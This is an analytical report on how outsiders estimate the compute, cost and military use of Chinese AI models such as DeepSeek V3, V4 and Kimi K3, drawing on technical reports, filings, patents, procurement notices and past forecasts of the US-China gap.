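Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice, which is below 100% partly because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, gives 30 to 50% as typical for large training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, also published by Epoch, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15 to 35% for Chinese labs because the H800 has slower links and memory than the H100.

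DeepSeek used 2.664 million chip-hours for the main stage of training. It did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, for which Denain and Wu put the H800's peak at about 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second. The chips would have performed 1.45 × 10^25 operations at full speed, and between 2.2 and 5.1 × 10^24 at 15 to 35% utilisation. The first estimate falls inside this range and implies a utilisation of about 23%. Assuming 16-bit arithmetic, for which the chip's peak is a third lower, would have given a utilisation of 35%.

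Epoch prefers the first method where it has the figures, because the second usually requires a guess about utilisation. Using both tests whether the reported figures are consistent. Anyone can confirm the number of active parameters from V3's published weights, but the token count and chip-hours are DeepSeek's own unverified figures. If DeepSeek had severely understated its chip-hours, it would also have had to understate its tokens, or the chips would appear to have run impossibly fast.

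Other calculations support the reported hours. A formula in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts 2.9 × 10^24 operations and about 2.5 million chip-hours for V3, compared with the total of about 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, 11 times V3's total. Llama doesn't use a mixture of experts, so each token passes through all 405 billion parameters, 11 times as many as in V3, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. V3's design therefore explains most of the difference without any need to assume hidden chips.

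### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek calculated V3's training cost by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. The main stage of training took 96% of the hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 hours, and all the later training took 5,000.

The hourly price is notional, because DeepSeek described the chips as its own cluster. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assume, the same run would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million. The report states that the total covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments, although much of the public took it for the cost of developing the model. V3 got some of its reasoning skill from the outputs of a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, and 5,000 chip-hours can hardly have been enough to train that model too.

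The January 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 paper gave no training cost, according to CTV News. The version published in *Nature* that September put the cost at $294,000 in its supplementary material, on top of roughly $6 million for the V3 base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

The $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1 includes an experiment, which V3's total does not. According to *China's AI Model Lands on Nature Cover*, a blog post based on the supplement, DeepSeek used 512 H800s for 198 hours on R1-Zero, the experimental predecessor, and for 80 hours on R1. At $2 per chip per hour, the two runs cost about $203,000 and $82,000. Most of the remaining $9,000 or so paid for generating training examples. The blog is a weak source, but its hours fit the official total. News reports, such as TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek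 claims R1 model training cost just $294K*, often attributed the full amount to the 80-hour run.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including weaker versions made for China, and had spent roughly $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek has not confirmed these numbers. If the chip count is right, V3's official training run would have taken less than three days on all of the chips. The rest of the time, they would have been available for experiments, for answering users' requests and for High-Flyer's trading.

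The two companies' figures are nearly 300 times apart, but they don't contradict each other:

| Figure | What it covers | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| $294,000 | Chip time to turn V3's base model into R1, including R1-Zero | What does it cost to add reasoning to a good base model? |
| $5.6 million | Chip time for V3's official training run | What would it cost to repeat the run with a finished recipe? |
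| About $1.6 billion | Servers available to DeepSeek and High-Flyer | What does a company need to own to find such recipes and serve its users? |

The second row is the relevant one for a competitor that has DeepSeek's recipe. The third row matters more to a government that wants to know whether chip controls will hold a lab back, because the lab needs spare chips to try out ideas that may fail.

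### What stock exchange filings add

Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, have disclosed part of the missing figure for the cost of experiments. Both had to publish detailed accounts before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Companies can face legal action over false statements in a listing document, so its figures are more reliable than those in a launch announcement.

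Denain and Wu combined these accounts with estimates of how much compute each company's released models had needed. For Z.ai, they used spending from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and for MiniMax, spending from October 2024 to September 2025. They compared each with models released about three months later, since companies pay for research before the model comes out:

| Company | Annual spending on research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
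|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, and models that the companies never released. If DeepSeek divided its spending in the same way, V3's $5.6 million would imply a research compute bill of about $25 million to $58 million. This estimate is rough because the largest of the three shares is more than twice the smallest, and DeepSeek may not resemble any of these companies.

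The spending totals are much more certain than the shares. Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02, which they put at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's accounts include the computing services it bought from other companies but not the full cost of its own equipment, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

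Denain and Wu also tested whether followers save money by copying. A lab that already knows which ideas work at the frontier should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in its distillation complaint to MiniMax. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu considered three companies too few to settle the question.

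### What DeepSeek and Moonshot disclosed in 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the number of layers, the learning rates, the batch sizes and the number of training tokens, but its account of the training set-up doesn't include the type or number of chips, the hours or the cost. Its description of the data lists mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, with an emphasis on scientific papers, but doesn't give sources or proportions.

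DeepSeek tested software that speeds up mixture-of-experts models on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The software was 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good alternatives for general inference (running a finished model). This shows that DeepSeek was preparing its software for Huawei's chips, but not that it trained V4 on them.

An outsider can still use the first formula, because DeepSeek published V4's active parameters and tokens. Moonshot did the same for Kimi K2 in *Kimi K2* (2025), but not for K3:

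| Model | All parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
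| Kimi K3 | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | not disclosed | about 1 to 2 × 10^25 |

V4 Pro took about three times as much compute as V3. If DeepSeek used its chips as efficiently as it did for V3, the run needed about 7.9 million H800 hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour. The real number of hours was probably higher. DeepSeek described sudden jumps in the model's error during training, which it at first handled by returning to an earlier saved state. Repeating that work used chip time without adding to the token count.

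The estimate for V4 Pro is also just below 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risks", as Epoch AI notes. The formula leaves out everything after the main stage of training, so the total could easily exceed that level.

The range for Kimi K3 assumes that Moonshot used as many tokens as for K2 at the lower end, and as many as DeepSeek used for V4 Pro at the upper end. At V3's efficiency, that is about 8 to 17 million H800 hours, or $16 million to $33 million. According to 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, Moonshot did not publish the number or type of its chips, or the hours. The article guesses that Moonshot's resources are similar to DeepSeek's, with thousands of chips of the H100's generation but no large installations of Nvidia's newer GB200 systems. It cites no evidence for this, so the guess deserves less weight than the calculations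 above.

Moonshot was more open about later training. Its 47-page report lists 51,219,741 sandboxes (temporary, isolated computers in which the model practises using tools) created during training and testing, according to *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停* (许, 2026). The article also notes that Moonshot did not fully publish the training data, the models that scored K3's practice answers or the complete training process. An analyst can't convert sandboxes into compute without knowing how long each ran and how much text the model wrote in it. But the number suggests that later training took substantial compute for K3, whereas it took only 0.2% of V3's chip-hours. As labs move more of their compute into this stage, the six-operations formula will understate their total by more.

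Compute counts also don't measure improvements in method. Moonshot AI claimed on its launch page, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3's design and training made about 2.5 times better use of compute than K2's. K3 has about 3.2 times as many active parameters as K2, so training it on the same number of tokens would have taken about 3.2 times as much compute. If Moonshot's claim is right, K2 would have needed about eight times its original compute to gain as much.

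### When the developer discloses nothing

Outsiders can't count the active parameters of closed models such as ByteDance's Doubao, but Epoch can estimate their compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models for which both are known, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the closed model's score. It combines the estimates from many benchmarks with whatever else it knows about the developer's chips.

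Epoch labels its figures by how uncertain they are. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of three of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of ten and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 31. If a speculative estimate is 10^25 operations, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from about 3 × 10^23, a tenth of V3's compute, to 3 × 10^26.

This method probably overestimates how much compute a lab used if the lab uses compute efficiently, because its models need less to reach a given score. Contamination and distillation also inflate the estimate. Epoch reduces the problem by comparing models of similar efficiency. The estimate isn't independent evidence of ability, because it is derived from benchmark scores. Epoch tells users to exclude such figures from any study of how compute affects benchmarks.

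Another approach is to study data centres. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a report on what Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, reveals about China's shortage of compute. A data centre's size limits how much training can happen there, but does not show which lab uses it or for which model.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check almost all of an open-weight model's design. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) takes the layout of Moonshot's K3 from the configuration file released with the weights. Of the model's 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which compresses everything the model has read into a memory of fixed size, and 24 use a more conventional method that gives the model access to the whole text. The paper could not describe the layout of a rival 2.4-trillion-parameter model previewed days after K3, because the developer had not yet disclosed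 it.

Some claims can be checked with simple arithmetic. In the memory that Kimi Delta Attention keeps, older information fades, and the chip sometimes has to undo the fading by multiplying by a large number. If the information has faded almost to nothing, that number is too big for the chip's 16-bit format, and the chip has to use a slower calculation. According to *Kimi K3*, a set of notes by Diogenes / Oratis, Moonshot limited the fading to a factor of e^5 per token, and the chip handles 16 tokens at a time. The largest possible number is therefore e^80, or about 5.5 × 10^34, which is below the format's maximum of about 3.4 × 10^38. The notes usefully separate what Moonshot's report states, what the note-takers verified on public pages, and what they inferred.

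Researchers can also study a published method themselves. *Complex KDA* (2026), a follow-up paper on Kimi Delta Attention and how to extend it, came from a team with computing time on several European public supercomputers. SemiAnalysis worked through the mathematics of the code that Moonshot released for Kimi Delta Attention. Testing the claimed 2.5-fold gain would cost far more, because it would require training models of several sizes with both the old recipe and the new one.

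When competitors adopt a method, that is another kind of evidence that it works. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, traces several parts of K3 to DeepSeek, including the way its conventional layers save memory, which DeepSeek introduced with V2. Moonshot's training run for K3 probably cost tens of millions of dollars, so the company is unlikely to have used a competitor's method in it without good evidence that the method worked.

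Outsiders can confirm the benchmark scores in a report only by rerunning the tests. Unflattering results deserve more trust, because a developer has little reason to invent them. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro's base model scored 59.2 on BigCodeBench, a programming test, below the 63.9 of the older and much smaller V3.2. Moonshot reported that K3 failed to produce a working attack in 75% of its tests of breaking into the core of an operating system, according to *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of the report. This fits K3's weak ExploitBench results in the British and American tests.

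Compute is a weak guide to capability across labs. Llama 3.1 405B used 11 times as many chip-hours as V3 and performed about as well or worse. Compute is a better guide within one lab, because the methods change less from one model to the next. V4 Pro's tripled compute is therefore a reason to expect a stronger model than V3, but it doesn't show how V4 Pro compares with GPT-5.5, whose compute OpenAI has not published.

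### Interviews and contributor lists

Chinese-language material can show what limits a lab, a subject that technical reports rarely discuss. In an interview published in English in 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. This fits the accounting above, in which a single training run costs little compared with the chips needed for research. However, Liang had an interest in making the chip controls look like the only thing holding DeepSeek back.

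Reports by Chinese labs often end with a long list of contributors, which journalists use to identify the people behind a model. 雷峰网's *谁在训练 Kimi K3 ?*, published four days after K3's weights, profiles the team in this way. The lists can help an analyst follow researchers between labs, and they give a rough idea of a team's size. They are poor evidence of cost because they don't show how long anyone worked on the model.

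## What can patents, military procurement notices and publication counts show?

A technical report covers one model from one lab, so analysts who want to compare whole countries often count large sets of documents, such as patents and research papers. These counts put China far ahead of the United States in AI, although most tests of the two countries' best models put China several months behind.

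### Patent counts

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, counts patent families. A family is all the applications, across countries, for the same invention. According to WIPO's 2024 *Patent Landscape Report*, inventors in China had more than 38,000 families in generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) between 2014 and 2023, compared with about 6,300 for inventors in the United States. WIPO went by the inventors' addresses, so an invention from Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing would count as Chinese.

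Few of these patent families concerned large language models such as DeepSeek or GPT. WIPO identified only about 1,300 worldwide, compared with 9,700 concerning generative adversarial networks, an older technique used mainly for images.

WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) extends the count to 2025, when language models accounted for more than 14,100 new patent families. Inventors in China published over 43,000 generative-AI families in 2024 and 2025, about three quarters of the world total. American output grew faster, from about 1,185 families in 2023 to over 4,380 in 2025. Epoch AI put the average lag of Chinese models at seven months over roughly the same years, so China had a large lead in patents while its models were behind.

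The ranking of individual patent owners is no better as a guide:

| Patent owner | Generative-AI families, 2014–2025 | Business |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | 2,985 | Telecoms and investment |
| Tencent | 2,702 | WeChat, the Hunyuan models |
| Ping An | 2,240 | Insurance |
| Baidu | 1,902 | Search, the Ernie models |
| State Grid | 1,144 | Electricity |
| Alphabet | 1,083 | Google, the Gemini models |
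| OpenAI | 35 filings | The GPT models |

Google is the only one of the three leading American developers among the top 25 owners of patent families. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax are not in the top 25 either, so none of them can have had more than about 350 families. Ranking labs this way would put an insurer and an electricity company ahead of every Chinese start-up with a major open-weight model.

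Chinese companies have had reasons to file for patents that have little to do with the invention. Local governments subsidised patents for years, until the national patent office ordered them to phase out the subsidies by 2025. Patents also help a company qualify as a high-tech enterprise, which cuts its income tax rate from 25% to 15%. Filing abroad costs more and earns none of these benefits, so it is a better sign that the owner thinks the invention is valuable. Only about 9% of the patent families published in 2025 had filings in two or more jurisdictions, and Chinese applicants file mostly at home. The share is low partly because these families are recent, and many applicants add other countries later.

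Patent offices also typically publish an application 18 months after the filing date. An application that appears in December 2026 dates from about June 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5. The 18-month delay is at least twice as long as most estimates of China's lag, which are between four and eight months. The delay can also produce sudden jumps in annual counts. SoftBank filed nearly all its patent families in 2023 and they came out in 2025, which helped raise Japan's annual total from 398 to 3,835. Without SoftBank, the total would have been roughly 860.

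The best labs have good reasons not to file patents. Applicants must explain their inventions publicly, and they would find it very hard to prove that a competitor used a patented training method inside its own data centre. OpenAI's few patents cover product features such as code generation and text editing, and WIPO inferred that the company relies mainly on trade secrets and speed. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so it has little to gain from patenting them.

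No study seems to have tested whether a country's patents predict how good its models will be later. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) comes closest, but it tests patents against market value. The researchers trained a language model to recognise AI patents in both countries and found that investors value them more highly than other patents. This was true even of patents from Chinese organisations outside the private market, which is evidence against dismissing Chinese AI patents as paperwork. Citations between patents showed that Chinese inventors relied heavily on American frontier work, while American inventors relied much less on Chinese work. This pattern fits the test results better than the raw patent counts do.

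### Highly cited papers

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) ranks countries by their research in 74 technologies. For each technology, it takes the most-cited 10% of papers from the past five years and counts how many come from each country. China came first in 69 technologies for 2021 to 2025, up from 66 in the previous edition. One of the three it gained was natural language processing, the field that language models come from, where the United States had narrowly led.

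ASPI says the tracker measures research effort and points to future capability, and does not present it as a ranking of current technology. That is a reasonable use, because a country with many good researchers has more people who could build a strong model. But the tracker counts a paper that barely makes the top 10% the same as one that changes the field. The 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, would have counted as a single paper, and it has now dropped out of the five-year window.

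Counting papers also understates the capabilities of companies that publish little. In WIPO's 2024 figures, the Chinese Academy of Sciences ranked first, with more than 1,100 papers on generative AI. OpenAI, which made the best model in the world at the time, ranked 325th, with 48. Citations are clearly the better measure, but they still put OpenAI only 13th, with 11,816 citations, or about 246 per paper.

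Citation habits also distort the comparison, because researchers tend to cite work from their own country and a large research community therefore raises its own totals. As American labs publish less about their methods and Chinese labs keep publishing, the count will also shift towards China even if the gap between their models stays the same.

### ChatBIT

Counting documents is a poor substitute for testing a model, but outsiders can't test the models that armed forces use. Individual papers, patents and purchasing notices are often the only open evidence about these models, so analysts have to read the documents closely.

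In November 2024, Reuters reported on a Chinese paper about ChatBIT, a chatbot for military use (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). Six researchers from three institutions had written it that June. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The researchers had adapted Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model from Meta, to process intelligence and supply information for operational decisions. Meta's licence forbids military use, and the company called this use unauthorised.

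The researchers trained the model further on 100,000 records of military conversations, according to The Decoder. This was a small trial, because even if each record had 1,000 tokens, the total would be 0.005% of the two trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 2. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* reported their claim that ChatBIT performed about 90% as well as GPT-4. The researchers did not explain how they measured this or say whether anyone was using the model. The figure is believable for a narrow test of military dialogue, but not for general ability, because Llama 2 13B was far weaker than GPT-4.

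The paper is good evidence that PLA researchers were willing to build on an American model. It doesn't show what the PLA's best model was, because outsiders don't know whether a stronger one existed in secret.

A later Reuters review, Baptista's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026), found other cases besides ChatBIT. It covered more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and reported that military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Many of the resulting models were small and specialised and can run locally without much computing power, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026). These papers and patents are the researchers' own accounts, so they are stronger evidence of distillation than a competitor's accusation, but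 they don't show whether companies such as Moonshot did the same.

### Military patents and tenders that name DeepSeek

In October 2025, Reuters published a review of hundreds of Chinese papers, patents and procurement records. *How Beijing’s army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025), TechCentral's copy of the story, opens with the P60, a military vehicle that the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled that February. According to the story, the P60 is powered by DeepSeek's model and can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. The model probably had a limited role, such as interpreting instructions, because DeepSeek had released R1 only weeks before the unveiling and large language models are slow for steering a vehicle.

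Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen. It also found a patent application from Beihang University, which does a lot of military aviation research. The application describes using DeepSeek to help a swarm of drones decide how to attack small, slow, low-flying targets, according to DroneXL (2025). An applicant can file such a patent without flying a swarm, so the application shows what the university claims to have invented but not whether it works.

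*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study from the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, found dozens of procurement documents for tools based on DeepSeek over six months. That is a tiny share of the notices on the procurement platform, which carries about 25,000 a day, or roughly 4.5 million in six months, although most of them presumably have nothing to do with software.

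Cheung said PLA contractors were increasingly using Chinese-made chips. Reuters found demand for Huawei chips but couldn't verify all the tenders Jamestown cited, according to the Taipei Times (2025). How the weapons work and how many the PLA has deployed are state secrets. A tender that names DeepSeek doesn't show that the company helped, because any unit can download the model's weights.

### How CSET studies procurement notices

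The largest open studies of PLA purchasing come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) searched PLA documents from 2023 and 2024 for Chinese keywords, then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to judge whether each match concerned AI. A keyword search alone would catch many ordinary products, because Chinese sellers use 智能 ("intelligent") about as freely as English-speaking sellers use "smart".

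After filtering, CSET had more than 9,000 requests for proposals. The number is easy to misread because CSET defines AI broadly enough to include driverless vehicles, virtual-reality equipment and data labelling. The researchers did not count requests by technique or military task because many were too vague to classify.

GPT-4.1 mini translated the documents and extracted the project details. The researchers read a large subset and checked the translations against the Chinese. Some requests were very specific, such as one for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was buying prototypes and expected some of them to fail.

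To trace suppliers, CSET uses award notices, which name the winner of a contract. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 of these for AI-related work in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. They checked repeat winners' websites and company registrations, credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies, and found 338 organisations with at least two contracts. State-owned defence groups and research institutes won the most contracts individually, but almost three quarters of the 338 were companies that declared no state ownership. Since CSET relied on the companies' own statements, some of them probably have hidden ties to the state.

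The 2,090 PLA notices in CSET's data that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. That average is less than a twentieth of the cost of DeepSeek-V3's official training run. A contract of that size can pay for servers and for adapting an existing model, but not for training a frontier model from scratch. The data leave out classified contracts, which could be much larger.

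### From a tender to a testable model

Tenders are most informative about capability when they name a model that outsiders can download. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a PLA laboratory that asked in May 2025 for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to run "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B for research on how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, and anyone can download and test that model. DeepSeek-V3's main training stage took 2.66 million chip-hours, or about 19 years on sixteen chips, so the laboratory could not have trained a frontier model on them.

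McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial labs, not the government, develop China's most capable models. If so, the tests by CAISI and AISI are also a rough guide to what the PLA can use. The PLA can train a downloaded model on its own data, remove its refusals and connect it to military sensors, so its version may be better at some military tasks than the one outsiders test. It could also be worse, since a unit with little hardware may have to run a smaller or older model.

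In November 2026, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China described other tenders that name Chinese models. In an October 2024 tender, the PLA wanted to run Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network, and in one from January 2026 it sought servers that could run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

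The committees also quoted a notice of 10 July for a cyber training range on which DeepSeek would support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from a notice that a unit in Anhui Province published in March 2025. The notices may be for two separate purchases, or for one purchase advertised again after a failed tender or a change of plan. Either way, someone counting notices would record two signs of interest, which is one reason to read them individually.

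The committees based their most serious claim on visits rather than a tender. They reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They had "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. Repeated visits are a reason to look for contracts or joint papers, but by themselves they don't show that Zhipu has built anything for the PLA.

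### Fewer documents to read

Foreign researchers are losing access to this material. In 2023, CNKI, China's largest academic database, cut off many foreign subscribers from dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. In February 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China issued rules on military information online, which prohibit publishing military secrets, defence-industry secrets and other undisclosed information, according to *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (Morris, 2026). Morris also finds that authoritative texts on how the PLA plans to fight are becoming fewer and more outdated, so analysts have to guess how it would use new technology.

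The requests that CSET studied are no longer online, and CSET left out references to individual documents because they are sensitive. It invites readers with questions about sources to contact its researchers. Because readers cannot look up the originals, they have to trust CSET's selection and translations more.

The missing documents also make trends hard to interpret. CSET counted 1,039 AI-related award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20%. A drop in a later year could mean that the PLA had lost interest in AI or had stopped publishing the notices.

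## Where have estimates of Chinese AI been wrong, and why?

Since 2021, some American officials, investors and journalists have declared that China had won the AI race, and others that it was years behind. Enough time has passed to check many of these claims. For the years since 2023, the most useful comparison is Epoch AI's reconstruction of the gap, which puts Chinese models seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. It relies partly on public benchmarks, which can overstate the ability of a model that trained on the questions, so it can reveal an error of a year but not one of a few weeks.

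### Wu Dao 2.0 and the race that China had "won"

In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) launched Wu Dao 2.0, which it said had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, wrote that the lab had "toppled" OpenAI, though only in the size of model it could train. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* went further, describing a system that could seemingly do everything GPT-3 could, and more. Tsinghua University, where the project's leader was a professor, promoted it as the world's largest natural-language model.

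Size was a poor measure of Wu Dao 2.0 because it was a mixture-of-experts model, like DeepSeek's V3, so its developers could add parameters without adding much computing. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) covers 26 Chinese models, including a more extreme example, Alibaba's M6-10T. It had 10 trillion parameters, about 57 times as many as GPT-3, but Alibaba trained it with about 5.5 × 10^21 operations, roughly one fifty-seventh of GPT-3's total.

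Ding and Xiao also found that Wu Dao 2.0 was several models under one name, including an image generator with 4 billion parameters and a language model in versions of 11 billion and 198 billion. No paper clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, so outsiders could hardly assess it. In Asterisk's interview *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding estimated that Chinese labs took one and a half to two years to match GPT-3 on various benchmarks. GPT-3 came out in May 2020, so by his estimate they caught up between late 2021 and mid-2022, some months after the headlines about Wu Dao.

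Ding and Xiao judged the top Chinese models to be not far behind Western ones. They based this partly on parameter counts, which they called a rough proxy, and partly on English tests on which Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 had set a record. All the models they studied came out before GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until 14 months after its release.

In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times that America had no "fighting chance" against China in 15 to 20 years and that this was "already a done deal" (interview carried by Insurance Journal, 2021). He based this forecast on the state of the Pentagon rather than a comparison of models. He thought the Defense Department had failed to carry out its own plans for AI and cyber security, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Leadership in Artificial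 Intelligence Is Still Possible*. He also called the cyber defences of some government departments "kindergarten level" (DW, *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says*, 2021).

Critics objected within days, including in The Next Web's *Sorry former Pentagon expert, but China is nowhere near winning* (2021). Thirteen months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Epoch's reconstruction shows American models ahead throughout the period it covers. Chaillan's forecast runs to at least 2036, so nobody can judge it yet, but his claim that the race was already over was wrong about models. He may have been right about military purchasing, which model tests don't measure.

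### "Two or three years behind"

After ChatGPT, estimates erred in the other direction and placed Chinese models too far behind. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts put the American lead at three years or more. Chinese researchers consulted for a June 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which the newsletter *America's China Strategy Has a Credibility Problem* excerpted, also thought their country's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. If they had been right, no Chinese model would have matched GPT-4 before 2025, but one passed it on Epoch's index in May 2024.

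That same month Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said that America was "well ahead, two or three years probably" (Fortune (2024)). He pointed to China's shortage of chips and to sanctions (Analytics India Magazine, *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*). The longest lag in Epoch's reconstruction is 14 months, so even the low end of his estimate was at least 10 months too long.

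Six months later, Schmidt told an audience at Harvard that the United States was falling behind. He cited Chinese subsidies, a larger supply of electricity and China's success in assembling enough chips, including powerful ones of its own (The Harvard Crimson, 2024). In a Bloomberg interview, quoted on CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said a meeting had convinced him China was two to two and a half years behind, and admitted he had been wrong. He changed his mind after Alibaba's Qwen and another Chinese model, apparently Tencent's Hunyuan, came out within a couple of weeks. He now thought China had caught up or was very close behind.

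The correction went too far, because the lag Epoch measured never fell below four months before the end of 2025. Schmidt's 2017 forecast has been more accurate. He expected America to keep its lead for five years and China then to catch up "extremely quickly", according to the World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017). The American lead lasted longer than five years, and Chinese developers have since closed much of the gap but have not overtaken American ones.

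### DeepSeek R1 and two opposite mistakes

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Many investors had concluded that strong models no longer needed large numbers of expensive chips.

Investors took DeepSeek's figure of about $6 million as the full cost of developing R1, but it covered only one official training run for V3, the model R1 was built on. thezvi likened this to comparing one company's spending on apples with another's on food. Investors were also wrong to expect demand for chips to fall. Demand for computing power grew as reasoning models spread, partly because of DeepSeek's own models, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Nvidia's shares reached a new record in June 2025.

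Others did not believe the low figure and assumed that DeepSeek was hiding chips. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC, without offering evidence, that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which it could not discuss because of US export controls. SemiAnalysis soon published a similar number, but its count included weaker chips made for China. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China wrote that DeepSeek "reportedly" used tens of thousands of restricted chips, so it was repeating outside estimates.

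Nobody has published proof of a secret stock of H100s, and V3's training run wouldn't have needed one, since the model's design accounts for the low number of chip-hours. DeepSeek could still have owned more chips than it admitted. A similar dispute followed V4 in 2026, when US officials asserted that DeepSeek had trained it on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. The company's silence about V4's chips is consistent with that accusation, but it could also be due to political pressure to use Huawei's chips.

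People also overestimated R1. thezvi puts DeepSeek roughly eight months behind the American labs at the time, although it had matched some important abilities sooner. Several things made R1 look stronger than it was. The app was free and showed the model's reasoning, which American companies then hid, so many people saw a model reason for the first time. DeepSeek released R1 as soon as it worked, leaving known faults for an update four months later. R1 also came out just before a series of American releases, which made it clear within two weeks that the American labs were still ahead.

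### From "eight months" to "weeks" in 2026

CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind has held up well for that model. It was less accurate for China as a whole, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was already only about five months behind on Epoch's index.

When V4 came out, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested that the gap might be widening, because American companies were using AI to speed up the development of their next models. On Epoch's index, the best public American model's lead over the best Chinese one instead halved in under three months, from 10.7 points in late April to 5.2 in mid-July. His suggestion fits the autumn data better, as the American lead on Artificial Analysis's index grew from 12 points to 18 between late October and the end of November, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2.

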